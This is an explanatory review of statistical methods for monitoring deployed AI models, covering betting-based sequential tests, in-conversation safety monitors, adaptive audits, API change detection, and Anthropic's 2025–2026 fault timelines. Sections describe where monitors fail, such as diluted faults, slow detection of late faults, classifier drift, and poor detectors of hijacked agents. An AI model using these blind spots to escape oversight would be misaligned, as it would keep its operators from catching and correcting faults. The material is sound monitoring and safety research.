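Most AI models, like most vaccines, go into use with no planned withdrawal date, so tests that need no planned end suit them well. But health records list an illness whether or not anyone suspects the vaccine, while a model's mistake can be counted only after someone works out the right answer, which never happens for many uses. Researchers have built monitors for several kinds of data, from confirmed errors to the probabilities a model computes for a single word of output.

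### Errors above a tolerance

Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas described an early monitor for confirmed errors in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2022), which they first posted online in 2021. A distribution shift is a change in the data a model receives or in the correct answers for that data. Many shifts do no harm. For example, a model that reads X-rays may read images from a new scanner just as well as it read the earlier ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas wanted an alarm only if the error rate rose by more than a set tolerance.

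Before launch, analysts calculate an upper confidence limit for the error rate on labelled data the model has not seen. After launch, they build a confidence sequence for the average error rate so far. They raise an alarm when the lower end of that sequence exceeds the earlier limit plus a tolerance. If each limit has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the false-alarm probability is at most 5%, however often they check the data.

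This method needs true labels for at least some cases, though they can arrive late. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues removed that requirement by training a second model to predict the first model's errors and testing the predicted errors instead of the real ones. That helps when labels are slow or expensive, but the alarm's reliability then depends on the second model. If a new treatment guideline makes last year's correct advice wrong, the questions look the same, so a model that predicts errors from the questions alone will miss the change.

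### The error rate now

An average since launch dilutes a recent problem, as cumulative counts do in vaccine monitoring. If a model errs in 5% of its first 1,000 cases and in 20% after that, its average error rate reaches 10% only after 500 more cases.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current risk instead. Their null hypothesis is that the expected loss on every case, given everything seen so far, is at most a limit ε. The loss, z, can be any number from 0 to 1. In the simplest version it is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. A gambler bets against the hypothesis, and each case multiplies the gambler's wealth by

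1 + λ(z − ε)

where λ is the stake, which the gambler must choose before seeing the case. An alarm occurs when the wealth reaches 1/δ, which by Ville's inequality keeps the false-alarm probability at or below δ.

With an error-rate threshold of ε = 10% and a stake of λ = 1.11, an error doubles the wealth and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.89. If the error rate rises to 20%, the wealth reaches 20 after about 67 cases. If it rises only to 12%, reaching 20 takes about 1,400 cases, even with the best stake for that rate.

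Timans and colleagues set the stake from the average loss so far and bet nothing while that average is below the limit. A long good period therefore doesn't use up the gambler's wealth, but the average still takes time to rise afterwards, and the worst-case delay they derive grows with the length of the good period. Averaging only recent cases shortens the delay but makes the test more sensitive to noise. In the example above, an average over the latest 50 cases would pass 10% about 17 cases into the bad period, instead of 500.

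They tried the method on three streams of data:

- photographs of objects, with a growing share of house numbers mixed in
- five years of satellite images, for a classifier trained on the 11 years before
- sensor readings from a ship's turbine as it wore out

The limit ε and the allowed false-alarm probability δ were both 10%. The plain running average of the loss followed the true risk closely but raised false alarms. The betting monitors kept the false-alarm rate within δ, as guaranteed, but took longer to detect a problem. Among them, the monitor based on multiplied wealth had the shortest delays on the satellite and turbine data.

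The guarantee covers one setting of the model at a time. Timans and colleagues run a separate betting-based test for each possible setting, such as each cut-off for calling an image an outlier, and discard any setting whose test raises an alarm. An operator who keeps switching to whichever setting still looks safe would need a further correction, which the paper does not provide.

### Shifts that change no answers

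Another family of monitors tests for any change in a model's scores by ranking each new score among all the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, the hundredth score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so a gambler who bets on particular ranks can expect no profit.

A sequential test that monitors a model's scores can raise an alarm over a change that affects none of its answers. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, Dubey and Huo (2026) simulated three such changes. A rank test raised alarms in 14%, 96% and 97% of the runs, while a monitor that counted wrong answers did so in 0.3%. The rank test's alarms were correct, since the scores had changed, but an operator would have found nothing to fix.

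Prinster, Han and colleagues reduced this problem in *WATCH* (2025). They give more weight to earlier cases that resemble the current inputs, so the test adapts to a mild shift, such as a hospital's patients becoming somewhat older. The test raises an alarm if the relation between inputs and correct answers changes, or if the inputs are so unlike the earlier ones that no reweighting can match them. The method also helps analysts tell the two causes apart.

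*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) uses ranks to monitor calibration, which is how well a model's stated probabilities match what happens. For each forecast, Farran records the probability that the model gave to outcomes at or below the one that occurred. If calibration is stable, these values keep the same distribution, even if the model is consistently overconfident. Farran's method, PITMonitor, bets that the distribution has changed. It places smaller stakes on bets that start later, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%.

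Farran tested it on 10,000 artificial data streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after, and compared it with seven detectors from a software library at their default settings. The table includes four of the seven. Delays are averages, in cases, over only the streams with a correct alarm.

| Detector | False alarms | Delay, sudden change | Delay, gradual change | Delay, change that spreads in stages |
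|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 60 | 168 | 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 405 | 666 | 2,050 |
| Page–Hinkley | 99.6% | 1 | 6 | 70 |

PITMonitor detected the change in 96.2% of the streams, which were all the streams in which it had not already raised a false alarm. ADWIN, which compares the averages of older and newer data, also detected every change that was not preceded by a false alarm, and was faster each time. However, its false alarm rate of 0.9% was measured over 2,500 cases, and Farran points out that its false alarms accumulate as the stream gets longer. The Page–Hinkley detector, a relative of Page's cumulative sum, raised a false alarm in almost every stream, presumably because its default threshold did not fit these data.

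PITMonitor ranks each case among all earlier ones, including those since a change, so evidence of the change fades unless the wealth soon reaches the alarm threshold. Its bets also adapt slowly after a long stable period, and Farran acknowledges that the method could miss a late change. It can also raise an alarm when calibration improves.

### A service that keeps changing

Operators replace models, retrain them and add documents while a service is running, and after each change they must decide what to do with the evidence collected so far. Dubey and Huo study a question-answering service that retrieves documents and returns a set of candidate answers. A miss occurs when the set omits the correct answer.

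For each new configuration, the operator draws fresh labelled questions. The operator uses them to set how readily the service includes an answer in the set and to calculate a certified upper limit on the miss rate, called the allowance. With 100 questions, a target of 10% misses and a 1.25% chance that the certified limit is wrong, the allowance is 17.5%. The same formula gives about 12% for 1,000 questions. The monitor tests whether misses exceed the allowance, not the target, so if the operator calibrates on only 100 questions, misses could rise from 10% to 17% and the monitor would not be expected to raise an alarm.

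The certificates create a problem of repeated testing. If 100 configurations each independently have a 5% chance of a wrong certificate, the chance that at least one is wrong is 99.4%. Dubey and Huo divide a single error budget among all the certificates, including those for configurations the operator discards, much as trialists divide alpha across interim looks. One gambler then bets against the service through all its configurations, carrying its wealth from each to the next. The false-alarm probability over the whole deployment is at most the certificate budget plus the gambler's alpha, no matter how many times the operator changes the system or why.

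The guarantee requires the operator to choose a configuration before drawing its questions and to fix the allowance before each query arrives. In a simulation where the operator set the allowance after seeing the outcome, the monitor raised false alarms 15% of the time instead of the permitted 5%.

For a more realistic test, Dubey and Huo replayed stored scores from Qwen2.5, a small open language model, on multiple-choice exam questions. After 500 queries, most runs switched to a single subject. A switch counted as harmful if a separate audit had found that the subject pushed the miss rate above the allowance. The monitor raised an alarm within 5,000 queries in all 210 runs with a harmful switch and in none of the 222 runs with a harmless switch or no switch. The harmful shifts must have been fairly large for the monitor to make no errors. In another experiment, the detection rate rose from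 31% to 99.6% as the excess over the allowance grew from two percentage points to four.

They also compared the betting monitor with Page's cumulative sum and a related detector on artificial data, and gave both detectors the true miss rate after the change. This helped with small changes, where the two detectors caught 92% to 94% of rises from 10% to 12.3% within 5,000 queries, compared with 60% for the betting monitor. For rises to 14.6% or more, all three caught about 98% or 99%. But the two detectors' thresholds suited a run of 5,000 queries, and over 20,000 queries they raised false alarms 19% to 27% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the betting monitor.

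Recalibrating when a model is replaced matters as much as raising the alarm. After a smaller model replaced the original, calibrating it on new questions kept the miss rate at 8.9%, while reusing the old model's scores let it rise to 15.4%.

The betting-based test needs the correct answer to every question it uses. Correct answers are available for exam questions but not for most questions people ask a chatbot.

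### Monitors inside a single conversation

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) work on a much smaller scale, monitoring a single output as a language model writes it. A second model, the verifier, scores the output's safety after each step. The monitor raises an alarm if the output seems to be becoming unsafe, so that the operator can stop it.

The simplest monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold. Analysts set the threshold using past conversations known to be safe or unsafe. With 99 safe conversations and a 5% false-alarm limit, they choose the highest threshold that flags at most four of them. A conversation counts as flagged if its score falls below the threshold at any step, so the calibration already allows for repeated looks, as the simulated maxima do in a tree scan. A stricter version lowers the threshold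 further in case the calibration conversations are unrepresentative by chance.

The more elaborate monitors use an e-process from a method called e-valuator. At each step, it estimates how much more probable the scores so far would be in a failed conversation than in a successful one. Schirmer and colleagues compared the two approaches on three tasks:

- **Mathematics problems.** Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of them and the much weaker Mistral-7B solved 26%. The monitors had to flag wrong solutions.
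- **Red-teaming conversations.** People tried to provoke a model into harmful replies, and a general-purpose safety classifier, Llama Guard, supplied the scores.
- **FineHarm.** These are single exchanges, with a verifier trained specifically to spot harmful output as it appears.

All the monitors kept false alarms within the chosen limit except the version of e-valuator with the strongest theoretical guarantee, which exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. Its guarantee assumes that the true probabilities of the scores are known, but in practice they have to be estimated.

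On average, the simple threshold detected failures sooner on every task, and it flagged wrong solutions to the mathematics problems about halfway through. These averages leave out failures that a monitor never flagged, so a monitor that catches more of the difficult ones can look slower than it is. That may explain part of the gap in mathematics, where one e-valuator had the highest power at low false-alarm limits. It cannot explain the gap on FineHarm, where the threshold also caught more failures. Analysts can also choose the threshold to limit missed failures instead of false alarms, which e-valuator does not allow.

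The choice of verifier affected power more than the statistical method did. Power was close to 100% with FineHarm's specialized verifier but stayed below 80% with Llama Guard. Replacing the mathematics verifier with the model's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no extra computation, cut power from over 90% to about 50% at a false-alarm limit of 30%.

None of this shows whether a deployment as a whole is becoming more dangerous. The 5% limit applies to each conversation, not to the whole period of surveillance, so a million safe conversations could produce 50,000 false alarms. A deployment-wide test could use the number of flags per day, but this would be an insensitive measure. If one conversation in 1,000 is unsafe, and the monitor flags 80% of those and 5% of the safe ones, doubling the share of unsafe conversations raises the share of flagged ones only from 5.08% to 5.15%.

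### Audits that choose their own cases

Expert review of an AI system's output is expensive, so auditors often examine only 10 to 50 cases and choose each one based on the last. Ordinary statistical tests are invalid under those conditions. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses a betting test instead. The null hypothesis is that the system meets a minimum standard in every group that makes up at least 5% of its inputs. The auditor can bet against the system's performance in any group and switch groups at any time, and the probability of a false alarm stays at or below 5%.

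One audit applied sequential testing to a language model that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Human reviewers had already labelled 81 notes in 28 categories. The model agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% by category, and the audit's standard was 83%. An automated auditor that was given only the text increasingly focused on the weak categories. The best of its four betting methods restarts its bets during the search, so early failed guesses do not count against later good ones.

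An audit takes far fewer cases when the auditor already suspects where the model is weak. An auditor who suspected the category with 58% agreement would need about 17 cases if the results matched their averages. In simulations with altered exam results, an auditor who knew where the weakness was needed 15 to 25 cases.

It is harder to declare that a system has passed. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can reliably pass a system until the auditor has used up a search budget fixed in advance. Even then, a pass means only that this auditor found no weak spot. In the simulations, auditors who sampled evenly from known groups often passed systems that had weak spots. The method audits a system as it stands, so a later update could make the result obsolete.

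### When one conversation affects the next

Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that statisticians should treat a deployment as one long dependent process instead of a series of separate answers, because users rephrase questions after poor replies, software tools feed their results into the next prompt, and updates alter the model. Xie suggests recording each interaction as a prompt, a response and any feedback, scoring it for a property such as accuracy or refusal of harmful requests, and running a change detector on the scores. The paper contains no experiments.

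The argument is sound, but it affects some of these monitors more than others. Timans and colleagues state their null hypothesis for each case given everything before it, so their guarantee holds even if each case influences the next. The same is true of the gambler in Dubey and Huo, although their certificates assume that scores keep the same distribution until the next configuration change. PITMonitor assumes that successive values are independent as long as nothing changes, and the conversation monitors assume that new conversations resemble the calibration set. A daily cycle, with schoolwork in the afternoon and medical worries at night, could break the last two assumptions without any fault in the model.

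### Checks from outside

People outside an AI company seldom have access to its error rates, but they can check whether the model it serves has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a very cheap way to do so. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible token a probability before it picks one. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and compare the average log probabilities in two sets of replies. The log probabilities vary slightly even when the model stays the same, partly because the provider's computers process many requests together. The researchers therefore shuffle the replies between the two sets many times to see how large a difference chance can produce.

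The method was tested on 290 altered versions of five open models. It scored an altered model higher than an unaltered one about 92% of the time, compared with 88% for a test of 100 algebra questions and 67% for a comparison of longer written replies. It could often detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks for a year would cost about $0.14 per model, compared with $332 for the algebra test and $146 for the comparison of replies.

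At that price, they could monitor 189 endpoints (the addresses where providers serve particular models) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. All but three involved models with publicly available weights, which users might expect to be the most stable.

The field study detected changes with a rule of thumb that did not control the false-alarm probability. For each endpoint, Chauvin and colleagues compared the latest 24 hourly replies with the 24 before them and flagged a change if the difference exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They had good reason to be strict, because the combined tracking time of 42.8 years contains about 375,000 hourly comparisons, and a test at the 5% level would have raised nearly 19,000 false alarms even if no model had changed. Nobody knows how often chance alone would satisfy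 the rule. A difference that far above average is practically impossible for normally distributed data, but without any assumption about the distribution, it could occur as often as once in 145 comparisons.

The researchers could not check the 37 cases directly either. They asked four providers about some of the earlier ones. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly. False alarms cannot have been very common, since even if all 37 cases were false alarms, there would be fewer than one per endpoint per year. A detector with a known average run length, such as the cumulative sum that Chauvin and colleagues mention as a possible improvement, would let readers estimate how many of the 37 to expect by chance.

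Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on one large marketplace returned log probabilities. A follow-up paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), uses only the text of the reply. Its method searches for prompts on which two first tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely. With the randomness setting at its minimum, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it alternates between the two. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so that only one of the tokens still appears.

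The researchers sampled 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and flagged eight changes, one of which matched a provider's announcement that it had replaced the model. They again used a fixed rule, which required the replies to stay close to the original pattern for at least four days and then differ from it for at least as long. This excludes brief fluctuations but delays confirmation by four days. Eight changes across 53 endpoints in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the first study. The new method may be more sensitive or raise more false alarms. The endpoints also differed, since the second study chose mainly cheap ones.

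Both methods detect change without measuring whether it is harmful, so new hardware can trigger them as easily as a damaged safety filter can. They can also miss a change that appears only later in a reply. They make more sense as a cheap first check, followed by a targeted audit after an alarm.

### Current practice

Public documents do little to help outsiders interpret these alarms. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine companies that serve their own models. Eight publish a changelog, but only two mark safety-relevant changes in it. Seven publish numerical safety results, but none lets outsiders verify that the model now answering requests is the one that produced those results. A company can also change a model without changing its name; the label "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases over 19 months. Six of the nine companies have terms that prohibit or could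 discourage independent benchmarking.

A company could run sequential tests on its own safety data without disclosing them in the documents that Abraham and Bucknall examined. Such tests are practical at scale, since Netflix already uses them on its software experiments. But the language-model monitors in this section that use confirmed outcomes have been tested only on simulated or stored data, where the correct answers were already available.

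In medicine, Dolin and colleagues argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) that hospitals and regulators should require tests with explicit error rates. They want separate tests for changes in the incoming data and for a decline in the model's performance, and they favour methods that need few labels. They cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. A plan need not include a sequential test, so the share that commits to one is presumably smaller.

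## Detection delay and alarm rates for a deployed AI model

Stored and simulated data cannot show how long a real fault goes unnoticed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published dated accounts of two groups of faults. In both, user complaints prompted the investigation, and the company's own evaluations missed most of the damage.

### Two documented cases

On 5 August 2025, a routing bug began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that the bug initially misrouted about 0.8% of requests. A few users complained in early August, but this looked like the usual variation in feedback. Two more bugs followed on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other could make a model discard its most likely next word. On 29 August,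 a routine change in how the servers shared work caused many more requests to be misrouted. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the routing bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

The second case is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes made it worse in March and April 2026. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in resumed sessions, and added an instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the tool reproduced the problems. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions by late April.

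| Fault | Start | Detection | Repair | Days from start to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | Investigation began in late August | 4 September | 30 |
| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | By 2 September | 2 September | 8 |
| Discarded words | 25–26 August 2025 | By 4 September, in Haiku 3.5 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 9 to 18 |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | Complaints soon after release | 7 April | 34 |
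| Deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | By 10 April | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 April 2026 | By 20 April, in a wider set of evaluations | 20 April | 4 |

The repair dates are for the first fix. The corrected routing did not reach every platform until 18 September.

Faults that produce error messages are much easier to catch than faults that produce poor answers, because a poor answer looks like any other when it reaches the user. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) describes an outage on 16 June 2026 in which about 10% of requests failed. It began at 17:23 UTC, and the company announced an investigation at 17:29. If one request in 1,000 normally fails and the rate jumps to one in ten, the maximized test would raise an alarm within a few dozen requests.

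Neither account gives failure rates, so the calculations below are only illustrative. They use the delay rule from the section on the maximized test, in which the expected count at the alarm is roughly the critical value divided by R ln R − R + 1. Unless stated otherwise, the critical value is 4.5, which suits very long surveillance.

### A fault that reaches few requests

If a share *s* of all requests is misrouted, and misrouted requests fail three times as often as others, the relative risk over the whole service is only 1 + 2*s*. The table assumes that the operator grades enough requests each day to expect 100 failures, for example 10,000 requests at a normal failure rate of 1%.

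| Share of requests affected | R over all requests | Expected failures before the alarm | Time to the alarm | Extra failures among graded requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 1.016 | 35,000 | 50 weeks | 570 |
| 5% | 1.10 | 930 | 9 days | 93 |
| 16% | 1.32 | 97 | 1 day | 31 |
| 100% | 3.00 | 3.5 | 50 minutes | 7 |

A share 20 times as large shortens the delay by a factor of about 365, because the delay is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the excess risk. This fits the dates in the first case, where the bug attracted only scattered complaints for three weeks and an investigation began around the time the share jumped. It also means a test of the total failure rate had practically no chance of finding the bug in its early weeks. Even 50 weeks is optimistic, since a 2% error in the baseline would hide a 1.6% rise.

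The operator can detect the problem much sooner by counting failures separately for each group of servers. If all the misrouted requests go to one group, and that group handles nothing else, its relative risk is 3 and the alarm comes after about 3.5 expected failures there. Because the group handles 0.8% of the traffic, that corresponds to about 430 expected failures across the service, or a little over four days. Searching many groups at once requires a higher critical value, but doubling it to 9 only doubles the delay. This approach, which is also the basis of the tree scan, works only if the records show which servers handled each request.

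Dilution also matters to outsiders who check whether a provider serves the model it advertises, because the provider could save money by answering only some requests with a cheaper model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore measures how the power of several tests changes with the share of replies that come from a compressed copy of the model.

### Flags from an imperfect classifier

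Operators often use a second model as a classifier to flag harmful conversations, because there are too many to grade by hand. Suppose a harm occurs in one conversation in 100,000, and the classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. In ten million conversations, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 10,000. If the harm rate doubles, the total number of flags rises by only 0.9%, from about 10,090 to about 10,180.

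By the delay rule, a test that counts flags would take about 110 million conversations to raise an alarm. If reviewers check every flag without error and the test counts only confirmed harms, it would take about 1.3 million. The reviewers would have to read only about 1,300 flagged conversations to confirm 23 harms.

Verification also protects against classifier drift. If the classifier's false-positive rate rises from 0.100% to 0.101%, perhaps because people start asking about a new subject, the number of flags grows by about as much as it would if the harm had doubled, and no critical value can separate the two cases.

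Published error rates suggest that the example is not too pessimistic. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that when 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the measured violations false. In that work, experts usually judged the false positives to be borderline rather than innocent, so a rise in flags could still mean that something had got worse for users.

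Detectors of hijacked AI agents (programs that an attacker has tricked into following hostile instructions) have much higher error rates. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector that ranked a random attack above a random non-attack 88% of the time. When attacks made up 2% of cases, and the threshold was meant to catch 80% of them, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If attacks made up 0.1% of cases, about one alert in 250 would be real.

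The same detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of harmless runs chosen to be difficult. If it catches 80% of attacks, a rise of five percentage points in the share of difficult harmless runs would add about as many flags as an increase in attacks from 2% to 4% of runs. An operator who tracks the number of flags would need to know that the mix of harmless runs had stayed the same before attributing a rise to attacks.

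Checking flagged conversations cannot reveal the harms that the classifier missed. To find those, reviewers have to read conversations chosen at random, which is very inefficient when harms are rare. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with a mental-health chatbot for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Clinicians read a random 600 of them without seeing the automated verdicts. Even if a sample of that size contains no missed cases, the rule of three can only put their rate below 0.5%, which is 500 times the rate of the harm in the example.

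### A fault that begins late

The Claude faults began long after launch, and tests based on cumulative counts respond slowly to a late change. If a service has produced 50 failures against 50 expected and its failure rate then doubles, after *x* more expected failures it will have produced 50 + 2*x* failures against 50 + *x* expected. The maximized test with a surveillance limit of 100 has a critical value of 3.952, which the statistic reaches when *x* is about 26.

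If the rate had been double from the start, the rule gives an alarm after about 10 expected failures. Detection takes about two and a half times as long here because the rate did not double until 50 expected failures. A later change may go undetected. If the rate doubles at 80 expected failures, the total when surveillance ends averages 120 failures against 100 expected, and the statistic is only 1.9.

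Page's cumulative sum does not have this weakness because it cannot fall below zero. In *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, Halme and Koivunen (2026) found in simulations that its average delay was longest when the change came at the start, since the sum then has to climb from zero. With a threshold of 4, it needs about 8.5 expected failures to detect a doubling of the failure rate, whenever the doubling occurs.

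That comparison makes the cumulative sum look better than it is, because a threshold of 4 allows a false alarm about once in 208 expected events. The chance of a false alarm within the first 100 expected events is nearly 40%, rather than 5%. Raising the threshold to about 6 lowers that chance to 5% but lengthens the delay to roughly 14 expected failures. At the same false-alarm probability, the cumulative sum detects the late change in about half the time the maximized test takes, but it is somewhat slower if the fault was there from the start.

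The ordinary cumulative sum still requires analysts to choose the size of the excess risk in advance. *CGR-CUSUM* (2022), a method for comparing failure rates at hospitals, instead estimates both the size of the increase and its starting date from the data. The maximized version of Wald's test also avoids the need to choose a size in advance.

### Restarting the test at each release

An operator could also deal with late faults by starting a new test whenever the model or its software changes, since each release is in a sense a new product. But software changes far more often than vaccines do. Anthropic fixed the bug that deleted reasoning in version 2.1.101 of Claude Code on 10 April 2026 and finished its repairs in version 2.1.116 ten days later. If each of the 15 version steps between them had its own test with a 5% false-alarm probability, the chance of at least one false alarm would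 be 54%.

Suppose each release lasts for five expected failures and gets a new maximized test with T = 5. That test has 45% power to detect a doubled failure rate. If the fault persists through later releases, the repeated tests detect it after about 8 expected failures on average. This is slightly faster than one long test, but only because the repeated tests are more prone to false alarms. Over 20 releases, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

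The operator could instead divide a total false-alarm probability of 5% among the 20 releases, giving each 0.25%. The chance of detecting the doubled rate within any one release then falls to roughly one in eight. Each restart discards the evidence gathered so far, so a persistent fault takes some 40 expected failures to find.

A better arrangement keeps one monitor running across all releases, as Dubey and Huo do when they carry a gambler's wealth from one configuration to the next. A cumulative sum can also continue across releases. The operator can reserve a small part of alpha for separate tests of major releases, where a large fault is most likely to appear in the first few days. Each release may still need its own expected count, since a new model can have a different normal failure rate.

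### Five hundred metrics

An operator will want to monitor many metrics at once, such as the rates of refusals, factual errors and private data leaks in each language and type of use. With 500 independent metrics, each tested at an alpha of 5%, a healthy service produces an average of 25 false alarms per surveillance period. An engineer who needed a week to clear each alarm would take about half a year to clear them all. If the metrics overlap, for example because one conversation counts towards several of them, the average is still 25, but the false alarms tend to come in bursts.

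One remedy is to control the family-wise error rate, the probability of even one false alarm on any metric. The simplest way is to divide alpha by 500, so that an e-process must reach a wealth of 10,000 instead of 20. If the bet is on a doubled risk and the risk has in fact doubled, wealth typically grows by a factor of about 2.7 for every 2.6 expected events. Reaching 20 then takes about 8 expected events, and reaching 10,000 takes about 24. Dividing alpha by 500 therefore triples the detection delay for each metric, a fairly small drawback given that it removes nearly all the false alarms.

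*Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (Hartog and Lei, 2026) describes methods that are less conservative than dividing alpha by the number of metrics and remain valid at every look. In one, a metric raises an alarm only if the average wealth is at least 20 in every group of metrics that contains it, including the group containing only that metric. Suppose three metrics have wealth of 50, 30 and 15. Dividing alpha by three would require wealth of 60, so none would raise an alarm. The averaging rule raises alarms for the first two, because the lowest average for any group containing the second metric is 22.5. The advantage is small when almost all of 500 metrics have low wealth, since they lower the averages.

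Operators who can tolerate some false alarms may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. With 500 e-processes and a rate of 5%, a single alarm still requires a wealth of 10,000, but ten metrics can raise alarms together once each has reached 1,000, which takes about 18 expected events if the risk has doubled. This suits AI services because one faulty update often worsens several metrics. For a decision as serious as withdrawing a model, the family-wise rate seems the better choice.

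Neither error rate is suitable for a monitor that runs indefinitely. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that if a monitor has a finite average run length, both rates are 100% in the worst case. This is because, if nothing ever changes, an operator who waits for the first alarm will eventually get one, and it must be false.

Error over patience divides the error rate by the average length of monitoring. An operator who accepts a false discovery rate of 10% over an average of 100 weeks can set the limit at 0.1% per week. With 500 metrics, an e-detector must then reach 500,000 to raise an alarm on its own, which takes about 34 expected events if the risk doubles. The guarantee holds even if the metrics depend on one another, provided each e-detector remains valid when the operator uses all of them to decide when to stop.

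### Events that come in clusters

The formulas for Poisson counts assume that events are independent, but failures of an AI service often come in groups. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a user's request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests usually went there too. About 30% of Claude Code users during the period had at least one misrouted message. A determined attacker can also produce hundreds of similar events in a day, and one campaign may use many accounts.

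Suppose that every underlying incident produces five reports, and that analysts count 20 reports when they expect 10. The statistic is 3.86, close to an alarm, and under the Poisson formula the probability of at least 20 reports by chance is about 0.3%. But the 20 reports come from only four incidents, against two expected, which gives a statistic of 0.77 and a probability of about 14%. Counting reports as if they were independent incidents overstates the information in the data by a factor of five.

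The simplest solution is to count only the first event from each user or campaign, much as Maro and colleagues ignored repeat diagnoses. The operator then has to decide which accounts belong to the same user or campaign, and the count no longer shows whether the affected users are suffering more. Analysts can also estimate how much the counts vary in normal periods and raise the critical value accordingly.

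Betting tests can have the same problem. The method of Timans and colleagues allows each case to influence the next, but its null hypothesis requires the expected error rate to stay below the limit even immediately after an error. If each mistake in a broken conversation makes the next more likely, that hypothesis can be false even though the service as a whole is within its limit. An alarm would then be formally correct but of little use to someone monitoring the whole service.

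### Labels, investigation and decisions

If grading the answers takes a week, the alarm comes a week later, whatever the test.

Automatic measures of quality should be used cautiously as a substitute for grading. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (November 2026) followed models through long series of tasks and compared their accuracy with measures that need no correct answers, such as the coherence and stability of replies. As the models failed, their replies became more alike and stayed coherent, so these measures moved in the wrong direction. No detector in the study gave reliable early warning. When the models could see the earlier dialogue, accuracy collapsed within the first 20 turns, before a detector had collected any normal data for comparison.

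Anthropic's evaluations had a similar weakness in 2025. The company explains that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a faulty model could still complete the test tasks. Its privacy rules protected users but also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made examples of the fault harder to find.

After a credible alarm, engineers still have to find the cause. The bug that deleted Claude Code's earlier reasoning had passed human and automated code reviews, and it affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments masked the bug when engineers tried to reproduce it, and Anthropic took over a week to confirm the cause. In 2025, the overlapping bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, and Anthropic did not immediately connect the surge in complaints on 29 August with that day's server change.

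The longest delay in the table followed a deliberate change. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning level because long waits made the program seem frozen. Its tests had already shown slightly lower quality, and users soon said that the tool seemed less intelligent. The company first tried to make the setting more visible, then restored the old default after 34 days. The delay was not a failure of detection, since an earlier statistical alarm would have given the company little new information.

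### When the reporting clocks start

Two US states set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents, and neither counts from when the fault began. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident, according to the statutory text reproduced by Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

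New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, that period can start with the developer's determination that an incident has occurred or with its "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The report goes to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

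A statistical alarm alone would probably not amount to discovery in California, because it shows only that a count has crossed a threshold. In New York, an alarm together with some confirmed cases might be enough for a reasonable belief, so the reporting period could start before the investigation ends. This is an inference from the wording, and the courts have not yet settled it.

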